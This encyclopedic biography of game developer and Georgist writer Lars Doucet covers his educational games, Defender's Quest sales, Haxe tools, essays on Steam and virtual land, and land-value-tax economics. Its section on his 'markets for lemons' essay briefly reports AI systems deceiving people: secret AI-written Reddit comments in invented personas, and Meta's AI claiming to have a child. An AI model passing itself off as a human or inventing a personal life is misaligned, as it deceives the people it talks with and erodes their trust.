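# Lars Doucet: from independent game developer to writer on land economics

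## Level Up Labs, Defender's Quest and the Haxe tools

Lars Doucet is a Norwegian-Texan programmer and writer in Bryan, Texas, who made video games for about fifteen years and now works on land valuation at the Center for Land Economics. He co-founded the studio Level Up Labs, was the full-time programmer of its best-known game, *Defender's Quest*, and helped maintain free tools that other developers use. In 2021 he won an essay contest with a review of *Progress and Poverty*, the 1879 book by the American economist Henry George, and he later wrote a book on the subject. Georgism, the school of thought George founded, holds that the community should share the value of land while labour and capital go untaxed. Its best-known proposal is a land value tax, which applies to the value of land but not to buildings or other improvements. Doucet describes his present field, on the Roots of Progress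 Institute's page *Lars Doucet*, as housing economics, property tax policy and open-source software for the civil service.

After a first degree in architecture, Doucet took a master's in visualization sciences at Texas A&M University, a program that mostly trained technical directors for film studios such as Pixar. He found he disliked computer animation and spent his time there working game design into the degree, as he told Eric Hauter in *Continuing the Quest* (2018).

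### Early applied games

Doucet's early games were educational. His thesis supervisor, Vinod Srinivasan, called this kind of work "applied gaming", meaning the use of game design or game technology for a purpose beyond the game. In his master's thesis, *Designing a Real-Time Strategy Game about Sustainable Energy Use* (2010), Doucet complained that most educational software puts facts or quizzes between the levels of an unrelated game. He wanted to build the facts into the rules, so that players would have to learn them to win.

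His attempt was *Super Energy Apocalypse* (2008), which he wrote for a contest on the casual-games site Jay Is Games. It came second out of 21 entries. The Houston Advanced Research Center, a Texas research organisation, then sponsored a revised version with real-world figures on energy and pollution. The player builds farms, mines and power plants by day, and zombies attack by night. Zombies grow stronger by eating rubbish, and every 100 units of smog raise all new arrivals by one level. Coal plants produce the most energy and use the cheapest fuel, but they also pollute the most. Natural gas plants match coal's output with less smog, but their fuel is scarcer. Nuclear plants emit no smog and produce about half as much energy as coal, but a zombie that eats their waste becomes a giant. Wind and solar depend on the weather, and geothermal plants work only on certain spots. Dead zombies turn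 into rubbish, and the player's trucks burn fuel hauling it to a landfill.

The two versions had drawn 3 million plays by November 2009. It is less clear how much players learned. Doucet gave 21 people a 13-point quiz about power plants before and after at least an hour of play. The average score rose by one point (p = 0.0626), just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Seven people gained two points or more, and three scored lower. On one question, about air pollution from nuclear plants, more people switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse, perhaps because they counted nuclear waste as air pollution. Doucet had no control group, all his participants were Texas A&M students, and nobody supervised the quiz. He acknowledged these limits, but in his abstract he states without qualification that players learned new things. His interviews are somewhat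 more encouraging. One student whose score did not change talked about why geothermal power suits only some places and what happens to solar power after dark.

Emily Short, a writer of interactive fiction, criticized the game's interface in *The Super Energy Apocalypse Approach*, a review for the trade site Gamasutra. She was often unsure how much energy each option used or how much it polluted, which were the comparisons the game was meant to teach. She still found the game "oddly compelling", with the zombies representing every disaster that pollution might bring.

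*CellCraft* (2010) was the project of Anthony Pecorella, a Wake Forest University graduate, who hired Doucet to program it. Pecorella had $25,000 from the MacArthur Foundation's 2009 Digital Media and Learning Competition. The player runs a single cell and has to save it from cold, starvation and viruses. To make an enzyme, the player gathers the right molecules, produces messenger RNA, gets it to a ribosome, and gets the ribosome to the endoplasmic reticulum, where the cell assembles the protein. To recover resources from worn-out mitochondria, the player has to learn that lysosomes recycle them.

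Peter Dunlap, a graduate student who also advised the project, tested 131 pupils at two schools in Winston-Salem before and after they played an early version for 30 minutes. Wake Forest University's *Building cells in the classroom* reported higher scores and better attitudes to science, and the university's later article *A good cell* called the gain in scores statistically significant. Neither article describes a comparison group, so this test may have the same weakness as Doucet's own. The game succeeded as entertainment, with 2.5 million plays in its first three months.

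*CellCraft* also started a quarrel over intelligent design, the doctrine that a purposeful designer, and not evolution alone, accounts for features of living things. In *CellCraft, a subversive little game* (2010), on The Panda's Thumb, the biology professor PZ Myers objected that intelligent platypuses hand the player each organelle ready-made and load the cell's spare genome with their own DNA in order to colonise another planet. He took these for ideas from intelligent design. He also pointed out that the credits thank Jed Macosko of Wake Forest and David DeWitt of Liberty University for biological guidance, and called both men notorious creationists. DeWitt directed Liberty's Center for Creation Studies, according to GeekDad's *CellCraft* (2010).

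Pecorella replied that evolution would have had "parents up in arms" and made the game harder to use in classrooms, which GeekDad thought a poor excuse. Another team member, Sam Flynn, gave a different reason in a post that Kotaku's *CellCraft Is One Intelligently Designed Cellular Biology Game* quoted at length. Flynn argued that an accurate game about evolution would leave the player with almost nothing to do, and that an inaccurate one would invite criticism. He denied any creationist intent and said that Pecorella had picked platypuses because they were cute. These answers explain why evolution is missing but leave open how far the advisers shaped the story. Macosko's role went beyond a listing in the credits, since Wake Forest University identifies him as the team's faculty science adviser. Most of what players have to learn is ordinary biology about how the parts of a cell work together;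 the problem is the story around it. Myers did not mention Doucet.

### Level Up Labs and Defender's Quest

Doucet and Pecorella later founded Level Up Labs, and each owned about half of it. Doucet was the only one who worked there full-time. Pecorella designed the first *Defender's Quest*, including most of its levels and difficulty settings, while keeping his job at Kongregate, a large site for free browser games. James Cavin wrote the story, and Kevin Penkin composed the music.

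In a tower defence game, the player places weapons beside a path to stop waves of enemies moving along it. In a role-playing game, a party of characters gains experience, equipment and new abilities. Doucet and Pecorella knew an early mobile game, *Final Fantasy Crystal Defenders*, that appeared to offer both, but its fighters were anonymous and could not develop between battles. In *Defender's Quest: Valley of the Forgotten*, every "tower" is a person with a name, equipment and a tree of skills to choose from. There are only six character classes, but players can create many more roles by specialising the characters' skills. Characters keep their experience between battles, so a player who gets stuck can replay earlier levels at a higher difficulty and return stronger.

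The team had planned to spend three to six months on the game and give it away. Free Flash games made most of their money from sponsorship, in which a portal paid to put its logo and link in a game to attract visitors. In *Defender's Quest* (2012), a sales report for Gamasutra, Doucet wrote that a top-quality game might bring in $25,000 and that about $50,000 was a nearly unreachable maximum. Because this income was limited, each extra month of work lowered the hourly pay of all four team members.

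The team released Defender's Quest on 19 January 2012, twenty months after they had started, and sold it for $6.99 on their own website. A free browser demo on the Flash portals sent players there. Many Kongregate users initially gave the demo one star because they had expected a whole game. Doucet argued with them, which went badly. Pecorella relabelled it as a demo and answered complaints politely, and the score recovered within days. From February, players could also buy the game inside Kongregate for about $5 in the site's own currency. Kongregate kept 30 percent of that, while the firm that processed direct payments kept 8 percent. Kongregate and Newgrounds, another portal, accounted for over 75 percent of the sales that Doucet could trace through discount coupons.

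By the time of that first report, the game had sold 13,846 copies for $70,716. Steam, Valve's dominant online store for PC games, began selling it on 30 October 2012, as did GOG and three smaller stores. In February 2013 Doucet announced 40,451 sales and gross revenue of $286,646 in a GOG forum post, *Steam vs GOG vs direct sales detailed breakdown for Defender's Quest* (2013). Readers can work out the split from the percentages in his second Gamasutra report, also called *Defender's Quest* (2013).

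| Channel | Share of gross revenue to February 2013 |
|---|---|
| Steam | about 59% (calculated from the other figures) |
| Own website and Kongregate currency | 32.6% |
| GOG | about 8.5% (14.5% of Steam's revenue) |
| Desura and Impulse together | under 0.4% (less than $1,000) |

These figures leave out GamersGate, which had asked him not to disclose its sales. They also make direct sales look stronger relative to Steam than they were, because direct sales had been open for over a year and Steam had been selling the game for less than four months. One 24-hour promotion on Steam brought in nearly $34,800, about half of what the game had earned before its Steam release. The total had to cover the stores' cuts, between $30,000 and $40,000 in expenses, and pay for about two years' work by the core team. Doucet called the result a decent living.

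Doucet told Destructoid for *Long tail* that the game had sold 73,616 copies by mid-2013 and that a third of its lifetime PC revenue had arrived in the preceding two weeks, mainly because it spent a week on Steam's front page at 67 percent off. He chose 67 percent over 66 because it lowered the price to $4.95, low enough for Steam's list of bestsellers under $5. By March 2014 the game had sold more than 125,000 copies. In a late 2013 post on the blog page headed *WhoLetsPlay*, Doucet called this sales pattern a "stegosaurus tail", a long decline with spikes whenever a store promotes the game. He advised developers to befriend their distributors and to watch them for "rent-seeking behavior", a concern he later developed much further in his essays on Steam. New terms from some of those distributors had already stopped him from publishing revenue by store.

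### From Flash to Haxe

The studio depended on Adobe as well as Steam, because *Defender's Quest* was a Flash program. Flash combined an animation and programming tool with a browser plug-in that ran the results on almost any computer. In his thesis, Doucet had credited its 98.9 percent installation rate for much of the reach of *Super Energy Apocalypse*. Four years later, in *Flash is dead, long live OpenFL!* (2014), he accused Adobe of slowly killing Flash through neglect. Adobe had dropped the Flash player for mobile phones, withdrawn Linux support from AIR (the system that let Flash programs such as *Defender's Quest* run on the desktop) and cancelled the next version of Flash's programming language. Doucet had put fifteen years into the platform, and his one commercial game could run only at 800 by 600 pixels and could not move to consoles.

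The popular alternative was Unity, a commercial game engine. Doucet objected that he would have to pay for each platform and wait for Unity's owners to fix its bugs, and that they might one day lose interest as Adobe had. He wrote that whatever he chose next, "no-one should be able to take it away from me." HTML5, the set of standards built into web browsers, would not work for the fast desktop game he wanted to sell on Steam. Writing everything in C++ would have required a lot of manual work for each operating system.

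Doucet settled on Haxe, an open-source programming language whose compiler translates a program into other languages, such as C++ for desktop computers or JavaScript for the web. Three free libraries build on it. Lime opens windows, loads files and handles drawing on each kind of machine. OpenFL reproduces Flash's commands, so a Flash programmer can reuse old code with modest changes. HaxeFlixel adds features most games need, such as collisions, cameras and controls. Doucet built his own engine for tower defence role-playing games on top of these libraries and kept it closed-source.

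Doucet listed the move's drawbacks as thin documentation, unfinished debugging tools and small differences in what appeared on each platform. Consoles were harder still, because their makers' confidentiality agreements kept the necessary code out of public repositories. Doucet admitted that he was not a neutral judge of Haxe. By the time he wrote *Where have all the Flash developers gone?* (2015), he was a core contributor to both OpenFL and HaxeFlixel.

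Doucet filled some of the gaps himself. He maintained flixel-ui, an add-on that provides menus and other interface elements for HaxeFlixel games, and a companion repository, flixel-editors. He also contributed firetongue, a framework for adapting a game's text to other languages, and bazaarBot, which simulates an economy.

*Defender's Quest DX*, released on Steam in 2016, put the original game's story and levels on the engine that Doucet was building for *Defender's Quest II*. It added high-definition graphics, adjustable resolution, controller support and many new languages. It uses the flixel-ui interface library and the firetongue localisation framework, both open to anyone. Versions for PlayStation 4, PlayStation Vita and Xbox One followed in early 2018, and that June a contract programmer was working on a Nintendo Switch version. The studio needed the money. Doucet told Hauter that the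 first game barely kept the company in business, and only as long as he kept updating it, while competition on Steam was growing. He was also trying to make his console code available to other developers who used the same tools.

### Defender's Quest 2

Doucet had announced the sequel on 30 October 2013, in *Defender's Quest II announced*, with a new visual designer, a new animator and Haxe in place of AIR. By the end of that year, pre-orders were bringing in more money each day than the first game. The sequel took another eleven years, partly because the updates that earned the first game promotions also took Doucet away from its successor.

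In April 2023 Level Up Labs reintroduced the game with a different art style, Armor Games Studios as publisher and a release planned for that year, as RPGamer reported in *Defender's Quest II* (2023). By then Xalavier Nelson Jr., founder of the studio Strange Scaffold, was its writer, co-lead and narrative director. Nelson told Kate Sánchez, in *Xalavier Nelson Jr. Wants You To Remember One Thing* (2024), that another studio had hired away the previous creative co-lead just as the publishing agreement arrived. Doucet turned to Nelson because he had a record of finishing games. Nelson wrote the story, in which Evni Hunt drives her crew across a land flooded with toxic gas, and organised production so that the game could ship. The artists, who were in Ukraine, were in a war zone almost as soon as they had a contract.

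Doucet left before the sequel to *Defender's Quest* was finished. In a statement on GOG's forum, under the heading *Much love to Lars Doucet*, he wrote that he was moving on from games after years of supplementing an unstable income with day jobs and side work. He no longer worked on the sequel daily, but the studio had not cancelled or abandoned it.

*Defender's Quest 2: Mists of Ruin* reached Steam on 30 January 2025, according to Datahumble's *Defender's Quest 2*, a page of Steam statistics. The GOG version seems to have come out about half a year later, since a customer welcomed its arrival in a comment, last edited on 25 July, in GOG's *Release* thread (2025). PC Gamer's *After a decade of delays, Defender's Quest 2 is finally out* recommended the game as comfort food for anyone nostalgic for the last years of Flash games. Players have been less enthusiastic. Of the 311 Steam reviews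 Datahumble counts, 61 percent are positive, whereas the first game still held the store's highest rating, "Overwhelmingly Positive", six years after its release.

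## The Fortress of Doors blog: Steam, virtual land and AI-generated content

While making games, Doucet also wrote about the games business on his personal blog, Fortress of Doors. He was blogging by February 2012, a month after the first *Defender's Quest* came out, and he reposted essays on Gamasutra, where other developers read them. A second audience came from Astral Codex Ten, the blog where Scott Alexander held the contest that Doucet won. Alexander linked to Doucet's "game design blog" when introducing him to readers in 2021. He pointed them to Fortress of Doors again that December, according to Scene Wiki's *Fortress Of Doors*, an index of the Astral Codex Ten archive.

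In *Piracy and the four currencies* (2012), Doucet argued that players pay for a game in money, time, hassle and "integrity", by which he meant guilt or the fear of legal trouble. The idea recurs in his later essays. He rated the role-playing game *Dragon Age II* at $60, five hours, 100 units of hassle (mostly from its copy protection) and no guilt. A pirated copy cost no money but took half an hour, 5 units of hassle and 10 of guilt, so it was lower in three of the four currencies. He made up the units and said he was not proposing a formal theory. Developers can't charge less than a pirate site, but they can make buying a game easier than pirating it. Doucet wrote that this reasoning had shaped how his team sold *Defender's Quest*. Many customers told him they bought it partly because they could keep their saved progress from the long demo.

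### Competing with Steam

In *So You Want To Compete With Steam* (2018), Doucet addressed the entrepreneurs who kept sending him plans for rival stores. His advice began with "Don't!" Players go where the games are and developers go where the players are, so a store that starts with neither struggles to attract either. Steam's customers also already had their friends, old games and credit card details there. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a service becomes more useful to each person as more people join it. Doucet thought that even a store better than Steam in every respect would fail because of it. The Economist also cited network effects in explaining Steam's dominance.

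New stores usually offered developers a lower commission than Steam's 30 percent. Doucet answered that Itch.io, a small store run by two people, already let developers keep everything, and famous developers were not rushing to use it. A lower commission helps developers only if the store sells enough copies. A $10 game that sells 1,000 copies on Steam earns its developer $7,000, so a store that charges no commission still has to sell 700 copies to match it. Developers also have to spend time uploading every new version of the game to each extra store.

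He told anyone who insisted on trying to do four things at once:

- Pay developers in cash to bring their best games.
- Make uploading a game almost effortless, ideally by copying Steam's programming interface so that developers have nothing to rebuild.
- Pay players to switch.
- Make buying and playing as easy as on Steam.

Paying players is difficult because contracts in the industry commonly require stores to match each other's prices, and free vouchers attract scammers. Doucet put the chance of success for a store that managed all four at no more than about 1 percent.

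A year later, he applied these tests to four new rivals in *So You Want To Compete With Steam: Epic, Discord, Kartridge, and RobotCache* (2019). He disclosed that Pecorella's employer, Kongregate, owned Kartridge and that he himself had done occasional contract work for Valve.

| Store | Developer's share of sales | Games in January 2019 | Doucet's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 88% | 14 | Clear favourite |
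| Kartridge | 100% of the first $10,000, then 90% of the next $40,000 for exclusive games | 559 | Respectable underdog, slightly ahead of Discord |
| Discord | 90% | 104 | Most disappointing |
| Robot Cache | 95%, plus 70% of resales | Not yet open | "Dead on arrival" |

Epic was doing much of what he had recommended. It was securing exclusive games, presumably with large payments, and giving players a free game every two weeks. It could also advertise to the players of its own hit, *Fortnite*. Discord had 130 million registered users for its chat service, but Doucet could barely find its game store. The home page did not mention it, and the link sat in a small menu under the name "Game Directory". Robot Cache planned to let players resell their games and to record ownership on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Doucet asked how the company would compensate a player whose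 games a thief had sold, but it had not answered when he published.

He also used his own surveys of developers. In the third annual survey, support for Steam's 30 percent cut was the lowest he had recorded, and respondents' top concern was unfair treatment by Steam's recommendation algorithms. Epic had left out user reviews, supposedly to please developers. But in Doucet's 2017 survey, only 22 percent of developers wanted Steam to remove user ratings, and 70 percent opposed letting individual developers opt out of reviews. He concluded that the developers who praised Epic's decision on social media were a vocal minority. He called the results informal and said the survey had many limitations, so the percentages are a rough guide to developers' opinions, and they do not directly measure players' opinions.

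His ranking has held up fairly well. Epic's store became the most substantial of the four, although its general manager testified in November 2023 that it was still not profitable. Doucet had defined winning as sales and customers, and he had not predicted when Epic would recoup its spending. He also suspected correctly that Discord would make its money mainly from Nitro, a $9.99 monthly subscription that then included a library of games. Discord removed the library in October 2019 because most subscribers did not play the games, but Nitro remained its main source of revenue. Kartridge and Robot Cache never became serious competitors.

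Steam remained the dominant store. In PC Gamer's *An architect of GameStop's long-forgotten Steam competitor*, Larry Kuperman, who helped build an earlier rival, credited Valve above all with creating a community. That fits Doucet's point about friends and habits, which a rival store cannot gain by offering a better commission.

### Land in online worlds

Doucet next criticized games that sold plots of virtual land. He published *Land speculators will kill your game's growth* on 26 August 2021, within weeks of winning Alexander's contest, and mentioned the win in the post. He was applying Henry George's theory of rent to games, but he had encountered the problem long before he read George. As a teenager in the 1990s, he had saved enough in *Ultima Online* to build a house but could not find a free plot anywhere.

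Game designers can create land at will, let players teleport, or make houses bigger inside than outside. Doucet argued that virtual land causes trouble only when designers give it three properties of real land: it is scarce, players need it or benefit from it, and it gains value from nearby people and attractions. An owner can then profit by leaving a plot idle while other players make the location more desirable. If holding the plot costs nothing, speculators have little reason to sell, so newcomers pay more or go without land.

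His main example was *EVE Online*, a space trading game that opened in 2003. Its factories were cheap to buy and maintain, and players needed them to make goods. Within days speculators had bought them all, left them idle and were asking $300 to $400 in real money for each. Ramin Shokrizade, an economist advising the game's makers, proposed much higher rents, so that only players who used their factories would want to keep them. According to Shokrizade, the change took several months to introduce and then drove the speculators out.

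Doucet called this effectively a land tax. A factory is ordinarily capital, which Georgists do not want to tax, but these factories were fixed in number and drew value from their location. The example is suggestive, but it rests on the recollection of the man who designed the remedy and, as a player, got rich from the shortage. Doucet acknowledged that he had not checked whether the reform lasted.

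*Final Fantasy XIV* had no such remedy. Players camped for hours to claim a vacant plot, and existing homeowners could jump the queue by moving house. The developers were planning a lottery, which Doucet expected to make buying less tedious without making land less scarce. Players were still short of housing two years later, according to City Live Glasgow's *Final Fantasy XIV housing crisis* (2023).

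Besides taxing land, Doucet suggested that designers could create more of it or make it less important to the game. Creating more works poorly when players want to live near each other, because the developer can add empty plots but not busy neighbourhoods. Doucet and the game designer Dan Cook developed the tax option in *Land value tax in online games and virtual worlds*, which Game Developer (formerly Gamasutra) published in April 2022. The games-industry firm Naavik later introduced Doucet on its podcast as a "virtual land economy consultant".

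The essay's immediate subject was *Axie Infinity* and other games that sold land for real money before there was much to do on it. Doucet expected early buyers to hold their plots indefinitely and charge everyone else rent. In Decentraland, another virtual world with land for sale, early buyers did profit at newcomers' expense, as he had warned, but they did so by selling near the top of a bubble rather than holding their land. They made more than $10,000 on average for each parcel they sold, while people who joined later typically made nothing or lost around $1,000 a parcel.

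### Markets for lemons and the Great Logging Off

In late December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Doucet published *AI: Markets for Lemons, and the Great Logging Off*. He opened by disclosing that the lead investor in his employer at the time, Geo Land Solutions, was Hydrazine Capital, a fund led by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He expected chatbots to fill the internet with convincing fake people, and many real people to leave it as a result.

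The argument is based on an economic model that George Akerlof published in 1970. Suppose half the used cars on sale are good and worth $10,000, and half are faulty "lemons" worth $4,000. Sellers know which kind they have, but buyers can't tell. A car picked at random is worth $7,000 on average, so a careful buyer will offer no more than that. Owners of lemons are happy to accept, but owners of good cars keep them or sell privately to people who trust them. The share of lemons rises and buyers lower their offers again, until only lemons are left, at $4,000. Even if only one car in ten were a lemon, the first offer would drop to $9,400.

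Doucet used the telephone to extend his argument from cars to people. The caller is the seller, and whoever answers spends time, one of his four currencies. When nearly all callers were people the family knew, everybody answered. Now that many are spammers, people ignore unknown numbers, including those of honest strangers. He argued that until recently spammers had to choose between sending one crude message to millions and deceiving a few people by hand, but that chatbots let them deceive people individually on a large scale. One person could run a thousand accounts that chat about knitting or trout fishing for months, then have them all push the same political opinion. Dating apps could fill with invented partners who eventually ask for money. Honest people would meet more suspicion and get less out of being online, and as they left, the proportion of fakes would rise.

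He did not think this was inevitable. Vehicle history reports and independent mechanics help buyers of used cars, and caller ID helps people screen calls. Several of his predictions concern equivalent remedies for the internet. He listed seven on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, and asked traders how many would come true by the end of 2027:

1. Large open social networks such as Twitter decline, and people move to separate, smaller communities.
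2. Accounts verified as human become more valuable, and platforms watch their users more closely.
3. People place more value on private socialising.
4. "Offline" culture revives, to the point of becoming a fetish.
5. Some people sink further into the online world as AI creates stronger addictions.
6. Cultures that spend more time offline outcompete those that are always online.
7. Property prices keep rising.

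The last prediction follows from his reading of land economics. He expected people who logged off to pay more to live near each other, and landowners to receive much of the gain from higher productivity. In June 2025 traders expected 4.5 of the seven predictions to come true. They were partly guessing Doucet's own opinion, because he will be the only judge and set no numerical thresholds.

By 2025 there was good evidence for his premise that chatbots could pass as people in open forums. That April it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum, some in the voices of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *9th June 2024*, had already recorded Meta's AI telling an education group that it had a child in a New York City gifted program. The existence of coordinated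 swarms is harder to establish. Doucet had asked on Manifold whether sophisticated networks of aged AI accounts would appear before the end of 2025. Trading closed at 85 percent, and in June 2026 Manifold's list of his markets still showed no resolution.

The second prediction has the clearest support. Soon after the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive said the company would use outside services to check that users were human. In December 2025, Australia began requiring large platforms to keep out children under 16, which pushes them to check who their users are. That rule was meant to protect children, so it supports Doucet's forecast of more surveillance but not his explanation for it.

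The evidence for a general exodus is weaker. Doucet's separate market on when Twitter would "actually collapse" was still open in June 2026. Higher property prices would prove little, since they could have many causes unrelated to fake accounts. Five years is also very short for one culture to outcompete another. In the essay, Doucet had suggested that sexual selection would weed out people prone to online addictions. A commenter on Manifold objected that natural selection works far too slowly for that. Doucet replied that evolution can sometimes be faster than people assume, but agreed that cultural change would probably outweigh it in humans.

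Writers have also applied the lemons model outside social media. The designer Frank Chimero, drawing on an argument by the writer Dan Luu, described hiring as a lemons market in which employers struggle to identify good candidates, candidates cannot see whether a company is dysfunctional, and automated applications make the sorting harder. Shokrizade, in *192. The 1970 "Lemon Law" Predicted the Age of Slop*, connected the model to low-quality content and to deception in the games industry's job market.

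Doucet named several ways he could be wrong. Chatbots might not get cheaper, and at a few cents a conversation their cost still discouraged mass spam. They have since become much cheaper and more capable, which has largely removed that obstacle. He also assumed that people need human contact to be happy and that AI cannot fully replace it. If many people are content with artificial company, they have less reason to log off, and his fifth prediction could come true instead of his fourth.

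Scott Alexander gave a different reason for doubt in an Astral Codex Ten post about chatbot propaganda, written in reply to another blogger, not Doucet. He argued that human propagandists already tailor their messages to different audiences, and that once ten people are doing so, a hundred more may add little. This is a strong reply to the fear that chatbots will change everyone's opinions. It has less force against the lemons argument, which only requires fakes to be common enough that people stop trusting strangers, even if the fakes persuade nobody.

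## The Progress and Poverty review and Land is a Big Deal

In *Lars Doucet — Progress, poverty, Georgism, & why rent is too damn high*, Doucet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had come across Georgism before, but the housing shortages he kept finding in online games made him take it seriously. In 2021 he reviewed George's *Progress and Poverty* for Astral Codex Ten's book review contest. Scott Alexander posted 17 finalists over several weeks, withholding the reviewers' names to avoid swaying the vote. Doucet's review appeared in mid-April, and the SSC Podcast (2021) released a recording of it on 17 April. Readers chose the winner by approval voting, in which each person can back any number of entries. Doucet won in July. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review Contest*, first prize was $5,000, five times what Alexander had originally promised.

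### George's argument

George asked why poverty persisted where industry was advancing fastest. In his answer, he separated three inputs to production. Land is everything nature supplies, including minerals and fish as well as building plots, and its owners receive rent. Labour is human effort, for which workers receive wages. Capital is wealth used to produce more wealth, such as tools and factories, and its owners receive interest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, Doucet stressed that people can make more capital but not more land. He treated even the ground that the Dutch have reclaimed from the sea as an improvement to the existing seabed.

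Doucet explained rent with three imaginary lots. Two can each produce 100 units of value and the third only 10. While one of the good lots is free for anyone to use, nobody will pay to work on the other. Once a landlord owns both, the best free alternative is the poor lot, so the landlord can charge up to 90 units and leave the worker with 10. This is the law of rent, usually credited to the economist David Ricardo, under which a site's rent is the difference between what it produces and what the best rent-free land produces. Patel asked why rival landlords would not undercut each other, as other sellers do. Doucet replied that landlords cannot create more sites in Manhattan, so the people who want to live there bid against each other. That is true where good sites are scarce, but rents would fall if landlords had more of them than tenants wanted.

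George thought that almost any progress would raise rents. A growing population lets people specialise and trade, which makes central sites more productive, and it pushes some people onto poorer land. New machinery lets people produce more, which takes more land and materials. Trustworthy neighbours also make a place more expensive. Landowners can charge more in all these cases without doing anything. Speculators who leave sites idle, as in the online games, force others onto worse land and raise rents further. George blamed recessions on the same process, since rents could climb until workers and investors earned too little to keep producing.

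George concluded that wages would tend towards a bare living however productive workers became, but American wages did not stay at that level. Doucet accepted that people were much better off materially in 2021 than in 1879, and that recessions had become rarer and milder. He argued that George's complaint still held because of inequality, rents and the rising cost of health care and college. High rents fit the theory well, but medical and tuition bills are harder to attribute to land. When Patel pointed out that San Francisco's software engineers live far above subsistence, Doucet answered that rents take time to catch up and depend on the average resident's productivity, so unusually productive people can still be better off.

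George's remedy was to let people keep their land but tax away its rent, ideally all of it. Modern Georgists often propose about 85 percent, to leave room for errors in valuation. A government could use the money to replace other taxes or pay every citizen a dividend.

### How the tax affects prices and rents

Suppose a site earns $10,000 a year, not counting its building, and buyers want a 5 percent return. They will pay $200,000 for it, because 5 percent of $200,000 is $10,000. If a permanent tax takes 80 percent of the rent, the owner keeps $2,000 a year. Buyers who still want 5 percent will now pay only $40,000:

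price = (rent − tax) ÷ required return = ($10,000 − $8,000) ÷ 0.05 = $40,000

Whoever owns the site when the government announces the tax loses $160,000. A later buyer pays $8,000 a year in tax but gets the land for $160,000 less, so is no worse off. Economists call this full capitalization. As the tax approaches 100 percent of the rent, the price approaches zero, although the site is as useful as before.

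The tenant's rent can stay at $10,000. The landlord was already charging as much as tenants would pay, and the tax does not make tenants richer or reduce the number of sites they can choose from. A tax on oil, by contrast, makes the least profitable wells close, so supply falls and the price rises. Landowners cannot reduce the supply of land, and they owe the tax even on an empty plot.

This reasoning assumes that the tax does not change the amount of land that owners offer for use, and that they already charge the full market rent. If rent control has kept a rent lower, the landlord may have room to raise it. Tenants may also pay more if the government spends the revenue on better schools or transport and the neighbourhood becomes more desirable.

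### Is land a large share of wealth?

After his win, strangers, including government officials, wrote to Doucet, and he decided he should find out whether George was right. Alexander published the results as three guest posts in December 2021. The third, on valuing land separately from buildings, pointed towards Doucet's next career. At the start of *Does Georgism Work?*, Doucet admitted that he was a Georgist and would be sad to find the philosophy false.

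In Part 1, Doucet answered the economist Paul Krugman, who accepted the theory but doubted that a land tax could fund a modern welfare state. Doucet compared twelve ways of estimating the total value of land in the United States in 2020, with results from $19 trillion to $65 trillion.

Most of the low estimates use the cost approach, which takes the market value of a property and subtracts what it would cost to replace the building, less depreciation. Doucet argued that this overvalues old buildings and so undervalues land. Suppose someone spent $10 million on an amusement park ten years ago, and the only interested buyers want to build apartments there. The roller coasters are worth nothing to them, or less than nothing if they have to pay for demolition, but the cost approach still subtracts a large sum for the rides. Federal Reserve figures for 1993 implied that the land of all American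 nonfinancial corporations was worth minus $4 billion.

The middle estimates rely more on actual land sales. One uses only sales of vacant land, which were surprisingly common near city centres. Another uses regression to separate the effect of each feature of a property on its price. The highest figures come from Georgist writers, some of whom simply take a share of national income as land rent and multiply it by ten.

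Doucet narrowed the range to between $24 trillion, from Federal Reserve data, and $44 trillion, from a book by Jeffrey Johnson Smith. He thought Smith's figure was probably closer. Smith had started from the vacant-land estimate for cities and added other kinds of land, including $6.6 trillion for federal land and minerals. Including federal land and minerals makes sense in a measure of national wealth but not in an estimate of new tax revenue, since the federal government would be taxing itself.

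To turn these values into yearly rents, Doucet multiplied them by 5 to 8 percent, which gave $1.2 trillion to $3.5 trillion. Even the lowest figure was more than the $1.05 trillion the federal government spent on Medicare and Medicaid in 2019, but it was only 14 percent of what federal, state and local governments collected in total. Doucet's most optimistic figure was 49 percent. On these numbers, Krugman's doubt still holds unless abolishing other taxes would greatly increase land rents. Some Georgists believe it would, but Doucet told Patel he wanted to see evidence for the strong version of that theory.

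He had better evidence for his argument that land is a large share of wealth. Land made up about 40 percent of American household assets and, by McKinsey's estimate, 35 percent of the world's real assets. His figures on inequality give George less support. The richest 1 percent of Americans owned 14.7 percent of real estate by value but 29 percent of all assets, so land is unequally distributed, but less so than other wealth.

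Doucet also calculated how a dividend might affect homeowners. The lowest rent estimate, shared among 209 million adult citizens, comes to about $5,700 each. If land is half of a property's value, a single adult with a home worth less than about $230,000 would receive more than they paid in land tax. But Patel pointed out that the government can spend the money only once, asking whether the tax was supposed to replace other taxes or pay for a basic income. Doucet agreed that voters would have to choose a mixture.

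### Can landlords pass the tax on?

In Part 2, Doucet relied mainly on a Danish study. Denmark taxes land separately from buildings. The central government values the land, and each municipality sets its own rate, which then had to be between 1.6 and 3.4 percent. In 2007 a reform merged 237 municipalities into 65, and each new one needed a single rate. Nobody had redrawn the map to change land taxes, so Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou (2017), in *Land Taxes and Housing Prices*, treated the resulting rate changes as a natural experiment. They studied 250 areas, where the tax rate rose in 139 and fell in 105, and compared the prices of 211,209 houses sold between 2001 and 2008.

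In 2003, before the government announced the reform, average prices in the two groups of areas were 2,000 kroner apart. By 2007, houses where the tax had gone up were selling for 78,000 kroner less than houses where it had gone down. In the main model, an extra yearly tax equal to 0.1 percent of a house's value lowered its price by about 4.3 percent. The price would fall by the same amount if buyers counted every future payment and discounted them at 2.3 percent a year (0.1 ÷ 0.023 is about 4.3). Høj and colleagues considered 2 to 3 percent a reasonable rate for Danish households and concluded that the tax was fully capitalized into house prices.

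The estimate is less exact than it looks, because its margin of error allows discount rates from roughly 1.5 to 5 percent. The 2008 figure implied 4.1 percent, outside the expected range, and the researchers set it aside because new land valuations and the financial crisis came that year. They also had no data on rents. Doucet inferred that landlords had not passed the tax on to tenants, because a landlord who could would have no reason to accept a lower price for the land. The inference is reasonable, but he went too far in writing that tenants would pay less. In the basic theory, rents stay the same, falling only if the tax brings idle land into use.

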